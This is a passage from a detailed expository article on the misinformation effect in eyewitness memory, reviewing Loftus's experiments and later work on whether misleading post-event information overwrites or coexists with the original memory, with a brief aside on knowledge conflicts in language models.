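# Misleading information after an event, and whether it overwrites the original memory or coexists with it

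## What the experiments measure and the rival explanations

The misinformation effect is the finding that people who receive misleading information after an event answer questions about it less accurately than people who do not. In a typical experiment, a witness watches slides of a burglary and sees the burglar put a hammer in his bag. Afterwards she reads an account that mentions a screwdriver instead of a hammer. When the experimenter asks which tool the burglar took, she reports a screwdriver.

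The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues published the first experiments of this kind in the mid-1970s. Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, list later studies from six countries and suggest that the same effect occurs outside the laboratory whenever witnesses talk to one another, follow the news or answer an interrogator's questions. Few researchers doubt that the effect exists. Pickrell, Bernstein and Loftus, in the review chapter *Misinformation effect*, write that the disagreement is about what happens to the memory of the original detail after a person absorbs the false one. The original memory may be gone, it may still be there but harder to reach, or it may be unaffected and the witness may have reported the false detail for some other reason.

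### The three stages of the experiment

Pansky et al. (2011) note that most experiments on the effect use some variant of a "three-stage paradigm", which consists of an event, later information about the event, and a memory test.

The event is usually a film or a sequence of slides containing a few details that the experimenter plans to ask about. Here the tool is one of these details, and the hammer is the original item. A careful experimenter shows the hammer to half of the participants and the screwdriver to the other half, then misleads each half toward the tool it didn't see. Otherwise a general preference for one tool could look like an effect of the later information.

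Participants receive the later information as a written narrative or a set of questions, with the false detail, called the misleading item, placed somewhere inconspicuous. In the best-known study, from 1978, the item was a road sign, mentioned in a question about a passing car. A participant who is thinking about the car has little reason to check the sign. In the control condition, the text mentions the item only in general terms, so the burglar has "a tool" or the car stops at "an intersection". Some experiments add a group that reads the correct detail. Comparing that group with the control condition shows how much a reminder helps, not how much a false detail harms.

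In the standard test, the participant then chooses between the original item and the misleading item, here the hammer and the screwdriver. A later variant, the modified test, replaces the screwdriver with a tool that nobody has mentioned, such as a wrench. The size of the misinformation effect is the share of people who chose the hammer in the control condition minus the share who chose it in the misled condition.

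The control condition accounts for people who overlook or forget the tool on their own, some of whom would answer "screwdriver" even if they had read nothing about one. Subtracting the errors in this condition leaves the change in answers that the later text produced, which may not reflect a change in memory. Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) cite a 1987 review in which Wells and Turtle found it still unclear whether misleading information alters what people remember or only what they report.

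### Several routes to the same wrong answer

Loftus and Hoffman illustrate the difficulty with Mike, who comes upon a robbery in a hardware store. The robber takes a hammer. Another customer, Maria, tells Mike that she saw a screwdriver, and when the police ask him which it was, he says "screwdriver". They point out that four customers in Mike's position might all have given that answer, each for a different reason. The main possibilities for the witness who read the account are as follows.

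| Explanation | Is the hammer still in memory? | Can she retrieve it? | Does she believe she saw a screwdriver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting: the screwdriver has replaced the hammer | No | No | Yes |
| Blocking: the screwdriver stands in the way of the hammer | Yes | Only with difficulty, or not at all | Usually |
| Response bias: she never noticed the hammer, or forgot it before reading | No, but the account did not remove it | No | Not necessarily; she may only be relying on what she read |
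| Response bias: she remembers both and trusts the account | Yes | Yes | Not from memory, though she may decide that she must have |
| Source confusion: she remembers the screwdriver and thinks it was in the slides | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |

On the overwriting view, the later information replaces the original memory, so no question can bring the original back. This was a provocative idea in the 1970s, when textbooks, as Loftus and Hoffman recall, taught that a stored memory lasts and that forgetting is a failure to find it. In milder versions of the view, the later information damages the earlier memory without removing it, which Loftus and Hoffman compare to making a photocopy of a photocopy. The witness might then retain something of the hammer, perhaps a metal head or a wooden handle, and whether the hammer is "still in memory" becomes a question of degree.

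Blocking is one of the coexistence explanations, which hold that both details remain in memory. When the experimenter asks about the tool, the witness thinks of the screwdriver and recalls the hammer only with effort, or not at all. Whether the hammer is blocked or overwritten may not affect her answer that day, but it matters a great deal for the theory of memory, because a different question or a better reminder might still recover a blocked memory. Overwriting and blocking both count as memory impairment, since in each case the later information has reduced the witness's ability to remember what she saw.

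If the explanation is response bias, reading the account changes the witness's choice but not her memory of the hammer. In the simplest case, she was looking at the burglar's face when the hammer went into the bag, so she has no memory of a tool from the slides. She remembers reading "screwdriver" and picks it. A person in the control condition who also missed the hammer has to guess, and will pick the hammer about half the time. The misled group therefore scores lower, although nobody in it has lost a memory.

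A witness may also remember both tools but defer to the text, since the experimenter supplied it and presumably knows what was in the slides. Loftus and colleagues list this trust in the experimenter's materials among the reasons for a "screwdriver" answer, and Pickrell and colleagues mention the related wish to give a socially acceptable reply. Loftus and Hoffman add that a witness may have noticed neither tool and be guessing. Such guesses produce errors, but they are equally common in the control and misled conditions, so they cannot explain the difference between the two.

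Source confusion is a mistake about where a memory comes from. The witness correctly remembers a screwdriver but wrongly attributes it to the slides. She is sincere, and she may be certain. Loftus and Hoffman describe two cases, which differ in what happens to the memory of the hammer. If Mike never noticed the hammer, he can mistake Maria's screwdriver for something he saw without losing any memory. If he did notice it, he may rebuild his memory of the robbery around the screwdriver and become less able to remember the hammer. Source confusion mainly explains what the witness believes (the last column of the table), while overwriting and blocking explain what happens to the memory of the hammer. A person can experience both source confusion and blocking.

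Whether source confusion can occur alongside overwriting is more contentious. Pickrell and colleagues argue that it cannot, because if the later information has altered the original memory, only one source is left and there is nothing to confuse it with. This argument holds if overwriting means that the word "screwdriver" has merged into the memory of the slides and left no separate memory of reading it. It is weaker if the memory of the hammer is gone but the memory of the written account survives, because the witness could still mistakenly conclude that the screwdriver came from the slides.

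Each of these explanations may account for part of the effect, since different people in the same experiment may reach "screwdriver" in different ways. Loftus and Hoffman argue that the share each explanation accounts for depends on how long people saw the event and on when they receive the false detail and the test. If Mike hears Maria's version within minutes but the police do not question him for months, he may have forgotten both tools by then, and his answer is very likely a guess. If the months pass before he talks to Maria and the police question him right afterwards, his memory of the hammer has faded by itself, Maria's screwdriver is fresh, and he adopts it. Loftus and Hoffman call this second case "misinformation acceptance". They think it deserves study because Mike has acquired a new memory, even though it reveals nothing about damage to old ones. An estimate of how much each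 explanation contributes would therefore apply only to experiments with similar timing.

### Why a failure to report the hammer does not show that it is gone

A person can fail to recall an acquaintance's name and then remember it an hour later. Koriat (2000) uses this experience to make the general point that memory holds far more than a person can recall at any given moment. The standard terms come from Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. Information is available if it is in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it at that moment with the cues at hand.

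Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment shows how to separate what is available in memory from what is accessible. High-school students in the Toronto area heard lists of words arranged by category, such as "weapons" followed by bomb and cannon. Half of the students then tried to write down the words on blank numbered lines, while the other half had sheets with the category names already on them. The experimenters treated both halves alike until the students opened their booklets, so what the students had in memory should have been the same on average. Apart from correct guesses, any advantage for the students with category names must therefore come from access. A student might have guessed "bomb" from "weapons" without remembering it, so Tulving and Pearlstone used published word-association norms to estimate how much guessing could contribute. They concluded that one cannot infer what is available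 in memory from what is accessible.

The method requires that the groups differ only at the time of the test. The misinformation experiment violates this requirement by design, because the misled and control groups are treated differently at the second stage, before the test. A difference in their answers may therefore reflect a difference in what they have in memory, what they can retrieve, or what they choose to report.

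It is therefore easier to rule out overwriting in a particular witness than to establish it. If a witness who reported a screwdriver later recalls the hammer, without luck or a hint, the written account did not erase her memory of it. If she fails to recall it, overwriting and blocking both remain possible, because an untried cue might still bring it back. Tulving and Pearlstone expected that stronger cues might bring back still more words, but added that their findings did not exclude the erasure of some information by other incoming information. One witness's recovery of the hammer also doesn't show that another witness still remembers it, and a person with no memory at all will choose correctly between two tools half the time. Partly for such reasons, Loftus and Hoffman doubted that the behavioural research of their day could settle what "impairment" means, and looked to new theory and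 to discoveries about the brain.

### Retroactive interference

Pickrell and colleagues trace the study of memory distortion to interference theory, which holds that people forget because other memories impair their ability to retrieve the one they want. When the interfering material comes after the material to be remembered, the effect is called retroactive interference.

The classic demonstration of retroactive interference uses lists of word pairs. A learner first studies pairs such as garden–spoon, written A–B, and then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as garden–letter, written A–C. At the test, the experimenter gives her "garden" and asks for its partner from the first list. A control group learns only the first list and spends the interval on something unrelated. If the learners of both lists remember fewer of the B words than the control group, the second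 list has interfered with their memory of the first.

Here too the cause is open to dispute. Learning "letter" might weaken or undo the link between "garden" and "spoon", which Loftus and Hoffman note an earlier generation called "unlearning". Or the link might be intact, but "letter" comes to mind first and blocks "spoon". These explanations closely resemble overwriting and blocking, with the burglar's tool as A, the hammer as B and the screwdriver as C.

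The parallel is imperfect, however, which explains why response bias takes up so much of the later debate. In the list experiment, both partners are correct, each for its own list, and the learner knows it. The written account of the burglary is presented as describing the same event the witness saw, so the screwdriver contradicts the hammer, and she may reasonably decide that the account is right. The list learner also studied "spoon" on purpose, often until she could produce it without error, whereas nobody told the witness to look at the tool.

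### False statements in a language model's prompt

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can end up in a similar position. Its parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights, the numerical settings learned in training. Its context is the text it receives when it answers, including the question, any documents and the earlier turns of a conversation. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when a user asks only for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the context includes a document with that mistake in it. This is a knowledge conflict. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the document has made the stored fact harder to retrieve or whether the model still retrieves the fact but follows the document. A model that had never learned the capital could also answer "Sydney" from the same document.

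## Loftus's first experiments and the claim of replacement (1974 to 1980)

In the early 1970s Elizabeth Loftus was a few years past her doctorate and studying semantic memory, the memory for words and general knowledge. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea* that she wanted to do research with a more obvious practical use and turned to the memory of witnesses because she was interested in legal matters. She began with leading questions, and over the next six years or so this work led to the claim that information received after an event can replace a person's memory of what they saw.

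### "Smashed" and the broken glass

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film the students described the accident and answered some questions. One group of nine read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" For the other four groups of nine, Loftus and Palmer replaced "hit" with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate was 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted", 34.0 for "hit" and 40.8 for "smashed". The actual speed of the cars made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40.

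Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations for the verb's effect. One was response bias, in which a student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph may choose 40 because of the word "smashed", though her memory of the film is unchanged. The other was that the verb changed her memory, so that she now remembers a worse accident than the one in the film. She might then also remember details that fit a bad accident but weren't in the film.

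For the second experiment they showed 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and another 50 how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. They did not ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed.

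A student who had given a high estimate might have inferred from it that there was broken glass, so Loftus and Palmer also compared students whose estimates were similar. Among those who had said 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, against 9% of the "hit" group. Averaged over all speed estimates, the gap between the groups was about 12 percentage points, compared with 18 without this control, so higher estimates explained only part of the verb's effect.

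They proposed that two kinds of information enter a person's memory of an event, what she perceived at the time and what somebody told her later. They thought the two merge over time until she can no longer tell which detail came from where: "All we have is one 'memory.'" This explanation combines two ideas that later researchers would separate, that the memory itself changes and that the person confuses its sources.

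The broken-glass result doesn't distinguish between overwriting and coexistence. Two-thirds of the "smashed" group said there was no glass. A student who remembered a week later only that the experimenter had mentioned a smash could have inferred the glass when she read the question. Because the film showed nothing that conflicted with broken glass, there was no original item for it to replace.

### The barn that was not in the film

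Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, asked whether a question could put an object into a person's memory. Her method relied on presuppositions, which are things that must be true for a question to make sense. For example, asking how fast a car was going when it ran the stop sign presupposes that there was a stop sign.

In the first of her four experiments, Loftus showed students a film of a five-car collision that included a stop sign. When the first question afterwards mentioned the sign, 53% of students said a few minutes later that they had seen it, compared with 35% when the first question mentioned a right turn instead. The question might only have reminded students of something they had seen. Loftus also proposed a "construction hypothesis", in which students picture the scene to answer the first question, add a stop sign because the question assumes one,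 and later report what they pictured. A question that presupposed something false could distinguish between these explanations, because a reminder cannot strengthen a memory of an object that was never there.

Loftus asked half of another 150 students how fast a white sports car in a film had been going when it passed the barn on a country road. The other half answered the same question without the barn. The film had no barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students asked about the barn (17.3%) said they had seen one, compared with 2 of the other 75 (2.7%). The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but more than four in five of the students asked about the barn did not report seeing it.

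Some of the thirteen may have said yes only because the word "barn" seemed familiar. To check, Loftus showed 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. A third of them then answered questions that presupposed five things the film had not shown, such as children getting on "the school bus". Another third were asked directly about the same five things, for example whether they had seen a school bus. The rest answered only filler questions. A week later, an average of 29.2% of the first group said they had seen the absent items, compared with 15.6% of the second and 8.4% of the third. The difference between the second and third groups could have been due to chance, so mentioning an item had far less effect than presupposing it.

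Only one of the five items contradicted the film. A man had been pushing the carriage, but the presupposition referred to a woman. Of the students who had read it, 54% said they had seen a woman, compared with 26% of those who had not. The 26% indicates how little many students had noticed in the first place.

The remaining experiment is the best early evidence that a false detail can blend with a true one. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half then answered a question about the leader of "the four demonstrators" and half about the leader of "the twelve". A week later the first group remembered 6.40 demonstrators on average and the second 8.85. Only one student in ten in each group gave the number from the question, so most were not repeating it. When Loftus left those students out, the averages still differed, at 6.67 and 8.50. But a student who only vaguely remembered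 how many demonstrators there were might have recalled "twelve" and adjusted it downwards, which would also produce an average between eight and twelve.

Loftus concluded that later information joins the representation of the event in memory and can alter it. When asked about the event, the witness rebuilds an image from this altered representation and answers from the image. On this account, the witness has no separate, unaltered record of the film. But nearly all the false details in these experiments were additions, such as a barn beside an empty road, that did not replace anything people had seen. To test replacement, Loftus needed a false detail that contradicted one people had seen.

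### The stop sign and the yield sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) used road signs to supply that rival in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, which reported a pilot study and five experiments with 1,242 people in all. They also replaced the written questions at the end with pictures. If people store words and images separately, a written question might lead them to the words they had read rather than the images they had seen. And if the original scene is still in memory, the original slide should match it and feel familiar, whereas an altered memory would no longer match.

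In the pilot study, 129 participants saw 30 slides in which a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half of them saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. The seventeenth of twenty questions afterwards asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign or, in the other version, at the yield sign. Later the participants looked through a series of slides and said whether they had seen each one before. Among those asked about the wrong sign, 71% said they had seen the slide with the correct sign and 70% said they had seen the slide with the other one. Loftus and three collaborators presented this study at a conference in 1975 under the title "Destruction of a Visual Memory by Verbal Information". The 1978 paper was more cautious, since most people had said yes to whichever sign came up first and the result might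 mean only that the two slides looked alike. From then on, participants saw both slides side by side and had to pick one, which is the standard test.

Experiment 1 gave this test to 195 students, who spent 20 minutes on an unrelated story between the questions and the test. When the question had named the sign they had seen, 75% chose the right slide, compared with 41% when it had named the other sign. There was no control condition, so the gap of 34 points includes both the help from a correct reminder and the harm from a false one. But 41% is lower than the 50% that guessing would produce, and forgetting alone cannot push a group below half, so some of these students must have chosen the wrong sign because they had read about it.

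People who chose the wrong sign after a misleading question may still have remembered the right one and deferred to the questionnaire, or gone along with what they took to be the experimenter's aim. In the second experiment, Loftus and colleagues added a control condition in which the question mentioned only "the intersection". Of the 30 people in each condition, 21 chose correctly after consistent information, 19 in the control condition and 13 after misleading information. All 90 then read an explanation that their questionnaire might have mentioned one sign, the other or neither, and were asked to mark which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned.

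Of the misled people who had chosen wrongly, 12% now got both answers right. Loftus and colleagues took this to show that few of them had been hiding a good memory of the original sign. But 12% was only two of 17 people, about as many as would get both right by guessing at random (one in six). These people thus gave no sign of knowing what had happened to them, which counts against deliberate agreement with the experimenter but doesn't explain why they didn't know. They would have answered the same way if the yield sign had erased their memory of the stop sign or blocked access to it, or if they had never looked at the stop sign. Getting both answers right also required remembering the questionnaire, so a person who remembered the stop sign but had forgotten question 17 could fail too.

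The third experiment was by far the largest, with 648 students. They took the test straight away or after 20 minutes, one day, two days or a week. Some filled in the questionnaire right after the slides, others just before the test. In the control condition, up to 87% chose the right sign immediately after the slides, but by two days the control group was doing no better than chance. Excluding the students tested straight away, misled students scored 46% if they had read the false detail soon after the slides and 31.5% if they had read it just before the test. When the false detail came just before the test, it did more damage the longer students had waited. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues have since repeated the experiment online in *The misinformation effect*.

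Loftus and colleagues inferred that a weak memory is easier to alter than a strong one. That may be true at 20 minutes or a day, when some people still remembered the sign, but it cannot fully explain the results after two days, when the drop in accuracy was clearest. By then, students in the control condition had no measurable memory of the sign, so there was hardly anything for a false detail to replace. Yet misled students still chose the wrong sign far more often than chance would predict, an effect Loftus and Hoffman would later call misinformation acceptance.

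The same students rated how sure they were of their answers. People were generally more confident when they were right, but those who had read the false detail just before the test were more confident when they were wrong. This could mean that they sincerely believed they had seen the suggested sign, or that they clearly remembered reading about it a few minutes earlier and thought what they had read was reliable.

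The 1978 paper mentions that Dooling and Christiaansen had found the opposite effect of timing the year before, with greater distortion when the new information came at the start of the interval. In their experiment, this information was the name of a famous person, whom readers already knew a good deal about. Neither team could explain why this would reverse the result.

Misleading information can replace the memory of a sign only if the viewer stored that memory in the first place, so the fourth experiment tested whether viewers had. Ninety people saw the slides and immediately afterwards filled in as much detail as they could on a sketch of the junction. When the sketch had no car on it, about a third drew or named the right sign. When it had a car near the junction to direct attention there, 60% of those who had seen the stop sign and 52% of those who had seen the yield sign did so. Loftus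 and colleagues concluded that at least half of the viewers had taken in the sign.

These figures allow a rough test of whether the whole effect comes from people who never noticed the sign. Suppose that 56%, the average of the two groups with the car, had the sign in memory. If everyone who had missed it followed the questionnaire, and everyone who had noticed it chose correctly, 56% would have been right in Experiment 1. Only 41% were. On these assumptions, about 15 people in a hundred had noticed the sign but still chose the other one twenty minutes later. They may have lost the memory, been unable to reach it, forgotten it in the ordinary way during the twenty minutes, or remembered it and trusted the questionnaire. The calculation leaves some room for memory impairment, but only about 15 of the 59 wrong answers in every hundred need such an explanation.

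The fifth experiment showed that the effect did not depend on one pair of signs. Eighty people saw a different accident with four critical details, such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and then read a description that might put a shovel there instead. They chose the right slide 70.8% of the time in the control condition and 55.3% of the time when misled. Loftus and colleagues suggested that this effect was smaller than with the signs because readers imagine a particular shovel and can reject the slide if its shovel looks different, whereas stop signs look alike. The experimenters also told participants that the description came from someone who had had much more time to look at the slides, which gave people with hazy memories a good reason to believe it.

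### From lower accuracy to a lost memory

Loftus and colleagues ended the 1978 paper with two interpretations and did not choose between them. The later information might alter the original memory, or both might remain and compete. Earlier in the paper they described the second possibility as a new and stronger representation that suppresses the original until it is, for all practical purposes, gone. They admitted that data like theirs could not settle the matter, because a memory that seems lost may still come back, for instance with a better cue.

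Several failed attempts to recover the original memory moved the argument toward replacement. One was the debriefing in Experiment 2, and another came from Loftus's second-guess studies, published in 1979. In the burglary example, the test would offer the hammer, the screwdriver and a wrench that nobody has mentioned. If the witness picked the screwdriver, the experimenter would tell her that it was wrong and let her choose again between the other two. Witnesses who still had some memory of the hammer, even one weaker than their memory of the screwdriver, should pick the hammer more often than the wrench. Loftus found that second choices were no better than chance.

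Chance performance on the second guess is stronger evidence than the first wrong answer, because the misleading item is no longer an option and the witness has no reason to defer to the account. It rules out the explanation that these people remember the hammer and say "screwdriver" to please the experimenter. But only people who chose the screwdriver get a second guess, and a disproportionate number of them never noticed the hammer, as the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985. Chance performance in such a group would be unsurprising even if the account had erased nothing.

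In *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain*, Elizabeth Loftus and Geoffrey Loftus (1980) questioned the textbook view that a stored memory lasts. They asked 169 people, and 84% of those with graduate training in psychology and 69% of the others took this view. Loftus and Loftus reviewed the evidence for it, including memories recovered under hypnosis and in psychoanalysis. The most famous evidence came from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who had stimulated the exposed brains of patients during operations and heard some of them describe what seemed to be scenes from their past. Only 40 of some 1,100 patients reported anything resembling a memory, only five of these described a complete episode, and nobody had established that the scenes were accurate recordings.

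They concluded that the evidence did not support permanent storage of everything, and they conjectured that some memories are destroyed for good. Their examples of memories that could not be brought back came from the misinformation experiments. They were right about the evidence for permanent storage, and this removed a reason for dismissing overwriting in advance. But it gives no positive evidence that overwriting happened to the witness who saw the red Datsun. That claim rested on the failed attempts at retrieval, and so on the assumption that those attempts were good enough to recover the original memory if it had survived.

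The answer also mattered outside the laboratory. In *Memory Modification and the Role of the Media*, Loftus and Banaji (1989) pointed out that if both memories survive, an investigator might recover the original with hypnosis or by taking the witness back to the context of the event, but if the original has changed, it can only be changed again. They also distinguished false information that supplements a memory, as with the barn, from false information that transforms it, as with the signs. By then Loftus had come to doubt that the search for a pristine original was worthwhile. The chapter compares memories to montages, in which old and new features blend, and calls for research on how old and new information interact.

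### Noticing the false detail

Even in the experiments that best supported replacement, many people resisted the false information. In 1978, 41% of the misled students still chose the right sign, and it is not obvious why they would if new information simply overwrote old. Loftus's explanation was discrepancy detection, the idea that people's memories change only if they fail to notice, while reading, that the new detail conflicts with what they saw. They are less likely to notice after a long delay, because the original memory has faded, or when the false detail appears in a minor clause. People were more likely to report a nonexistent moustache after a question that mentioned it in passing than after a question about its colour.

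Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, looked for more direct evidence in how fast people read. In their first experiment, 180 students saw slides of a wallet-snatching and then read an account of it on a computer, one sentence at a time, believing that they were judging a graduate student's writing. For half of them, the account contained false details, such as a restaurant sign in place of a tavern sign. On a standard test of seven critical details, the misled students chose the wrong alternative 44% of the time, compared with 29% in the control condition. On a second test, they had to say where they had come across each detail. Students who said that five of the false details were in the slides had spent an average of 7.6 seconds on each critical sentence, compared with 10.1 seconds for those who said this of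 only one. Reading time did not reliably predict performance on the first test, and Tousignant and colleagues could not explain why the two tests differed.

The students took no longer to answer the standard test after a misleading account than after a neutral one, and they were considerably surer of their wrong answers. If they had been weighing two conflicting memories during the test, one might expect them to hesitate. Whatever happened to the original detail had apparently happened before the test, although a student who had never noticed the tavern sign would also have had no conflicting memories to weigh.

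In the next two experiments, Tousignant and colleagues reduced the false information to a single detail, that a red-haired woman had short, curly black hair, and afterwards asked readers whether they had noticed any discrepancies. Of 60 naturally slow readers, 12% mentioned the hair, compared with one of 60 fast readers. Slow readers might differ from fast readers in other ways, so in the third experiment the researchers told 90 students to read either slowly or quickly. Of the slow readers, 11% mentioned the hair, and none of the fast readers did. In a fourth experiment, with 180 people, those told to read slowly also resisted the false detail better on a later test.

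The instruction to read slowly makes it fairly certain that careful reading protects people at least somewhat. Still, nearly nine in ten of the careful readers did not mention a change from red hair to black, and some of them may never have registered the hair color. Readers can notice a discrepancy only if they remember the original detail, so detection shows that the original was in memory at the time of reading. It also gives them a reason to distrust the account. Failure to detect a discrepancy leaves open whether the original was there and then disappeared. These results are compatible with overwriting, blocking and response bias.

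In *Reactions to Blatantly Contradictory Information* (1979), Loftus reported that people rejected a blatant falsehood about something they had seen clearly, such as an account that called a bright red wallet brown. People who had met the blatant falsehood were also less susceptible to the subtler false details around it, as if it had put them on their guard. For decades researchers cited the study as evidence that detecting one error works like a warning about the rest.

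O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, tested this in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the study plan before the data are collected. To their knowledge, nobody had replicated the protective effect. Their first experiment closely followed the original, giving all participants four subtle false details and half of them an additional blatant one. The second used a video, and some participants took a memory test before reading the misleading account. Neither experiment reproduced the resistance to the blatant falsehood or the protection against the subtle ones. Because such results can depend on how the data are analysed, O'Donnell and Chan also ran many alternative analyses, most of which showed no significant advantage from the blatant detail.

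Commenting on the replication in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, Loftus (2025) noted that it implies even blatant misinformation can influence people. The 1979 study's failure to replicate does not affect the findings on reading speed, which do not depend on that study. But a witness who saw a detail clearly can no longer be presumed safe from a false account of it. If she repeats the false version, it may be because her memory has changed or because she has accepted the account over her own memory.

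## Test order and warnings as signs that the original memory survives (from 1983)

The claim that misleading information replaces the original memory rested on failed attempts to recover that memory, so a single success could weaken the claim. In 1983 two teams reported successes, one by showing the test slides in the order of the event and the other by telling people that the account they had read contained mistakes.

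### The order of the test slides

Loftus's 1978 experiments showed witnesses slides that told a story, then tested them on pairs of slides in random order. A witness might have to choose between a stop sign and a yield sign straight after a pair from the end of the accident. D. A. Bekerian and J. M. Bowers, in *Eyewitness Testimony: Were We Misled?* (1983), began by repeating the experiment in this form. People saw one sign and then received a single piece of information implying the other. On the random-order test, according to Tousignant and colleagues, 60% still chose the right sign and 40% chose the suggested one. Weinberg, Wadsworth and Baron found about the same split that year with different materials.

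Bekerian and Bowers then gave the test in the order of the original slides, and the misinformation effect disappeared. The order of the test could not have changed what people had already stored, so if the questionnaire had erased the stop sign, testing in the original order could not have brought it back. Nor could the order have told a witness who never noticed the sign anything about it. The improvement must therefore have come from people who still had some memory of the sign but could not reach it, or did not rely on it, when the pairs came in random order. By this reasoning, which Tulving and Pearlstone had applied to their word lists, the result is more direct evidence against overwriting than any wrong answer is for it.

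The result proved hard to repeat. McCloskey and Zaragoza reported in 1985 that restoring the order made no difference in their own experiment. Abeles and Morton (1999), in *Avoiding Misinformation*, attributed this to how the false detail was presented. Bekerian and Bowers, like Loftus, had placed it in a questionnaire whose questions did not follow the order of events, while McCloskey and Zaragoza had placed it in a narrative that did. Abeles and Morton argued that the order of the test could help people distinguish the slides from the questionnaire, but not from a narrative in the same order.

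This explanation is reasonable, though it came after the results were known. A single experiment that varied the order of both the account and the test would check it better than a comparison between two laboratories. Abeles and Morton also cite two successful repetitions, one by Bowers and Bekerian themselves in 1984 and another by Newcombe and Siegal in 1997, which found a similar recovery in children.

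Another experiment, published in 1988, tested people who had already chosen the wrong detail. Loftus's second-guess studies had found no sign of a surviving memory in such people. When the experimenters gave the 1988 participants the original sequence, they became much more likely to retrieve the original detail, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Being tested again can itself prompt people to switch answers, but it would not obviously make their confidence a better guide to accuracy.

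The 1988 experimenters took their result to support response bias rather than the false detail blocking the original. On their view, a test in random order makes it hard for anyone to remember the sign, and the false detail only changes how people guess. Recovery through test order thus counts against overwriting, but it does not show that the false information made the original harder to retrieve.

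### Headed records

*Headed records* (Morton, Hammersley and Bekerian, 1985) made Bekerian and Bowers's result part of a general model of memory. It proposed that memory consists of separate, unconnected records, each with a heading. The heading contains some of the event's content and context, including the surroundings and the person's mood. To retrieve a record, a person has to match its heading, but she cannot recall the heading itself. She may therefore have a complete record of an event and fail to find it because she is searching with the wrong description.

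In the stop-sign experiment, the witness forms one record of the slides and another of the questionnaire. She retrieves the first record to make sense of the questions, so the second contains the yield sign along with some of what she saw. The first record does not change. If the test is in random order, she retrieves the second record and chooses the yield sign, believing she is remembering the slides. If the test follows the order of the event, she retrieves the first record.

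The model is a strict version of coexistence, since later information never changes an earlier record. It is hard to refute with a failure to remember, because any failure can be explained by the witness searching under the wrong heading. Testing it therefore depends on its predictions about which cues will work.

Abeles and Morton tested one such prediction, that pictures would be better than words at helping people retrieve a memory of something they had seen. They borrowed a design from Lindsay and Johnson in which the misleading description comes before the scene. Forty-eight people spent 30 seconds reading about the corner of a bedroom, counted backwards for 30 seconds and then looked at a photograph of it for another 30. For half of them, the description mentioned eight objects that were not in the photograph. They then said whether each of 32 objects had been in the photograph. Half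 saw the objects as a written list and half as small photographs.

On the written list, people who had read the misleading description accepted an average of 2.83 of the eight false objects, against 1.00 in the control condition. With photographs the averages were 1.58 and 1.08, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People tested with photographs also recognised more of the eight objects that only the picture had shown, 7.04 compared with 6.00 on the written list. The two groups were about equally unlikely to accept objects that had appeared nowhere, so a general readiness to say yes does not explain the result.

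Abeles and Morton saw this as further evidence for coexistence, but it bears on the question only indirectly. Because the false description came first, there was no earlier memory of the scene for it to overwrite. The false objects were additions, so nobody had to recover an original item that competed with them. People who had read about a mug and pictured one could also have rejected the photograph because its mug looked different from the one they had imagined, much as Loftus thought readers had rejected an unfamiliar-looking shovel. With only 12 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in the picture test.

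The explanation had also changed since 1983, when the order of the test was thought to lead people to a different record. In 1999 Abeles and Morton suggested that both kinds of test might lead to the same composite record, from which a picture retrieves only what the person saw and a word retrieves both what she saw and what she read.

### Warnings after the false account

A warning offers a different kind of help, by telling people about the narrative rather than the event. In 1982, Greene, Flynn and Loftus had warned some people that details in the narrative "may have been inaccurate" because the police cadet who supposedly wrote it was inexperienced. The warning helped only when it came before the narrative. This looked like evidence for overwriting, since people could apparently reject a false detail when they first encountered it but could not remove it later.

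Christiaansen and Ochalek (1983), in *Editing misleading information from memory*, saw two weaknesses in this experiment. The warning was mild and came with an excuse, so people might not have bothered to search their memories for mistakes. The experimenters also had not checked whether people had noticed the original details, a gap that weakened the second-guess studies too.

Christiaansen and Ochalek showed students 24 slides of a young man who may or may not have been shoplifting in a department store. The students then took a 31-item memory test that included the details the experimenters would later misreport. The main analyses used only the details that a student got right on this test. Some students then read a misleading narrative. The experimenters told some of these readers that it included a few inaccurate details, either immediately afterwards or about 45 minutes later, just before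 the final test. The first experiment used data from 61 people, after excluding eight students who had partly guessed its purpose.

In both of Christiaansen and Ochalek's experiments, the false narrative misled students who received no warning. But warned students set the false details aside and reported the original ones, even when the warning came after 45 minutes. The researchers concluded that the original and false details had coexisted in memory.

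The first memory test makes this much better evidence than the earlier work, because it largely removes people who never noticed the detail, though some correct first answers will have been lucky guesses. The test also gave students a memory of their own answer. A student could be right at the end by remembering that answer, whatever had happened to her memory of the slide.

### Avoiding the suspect item

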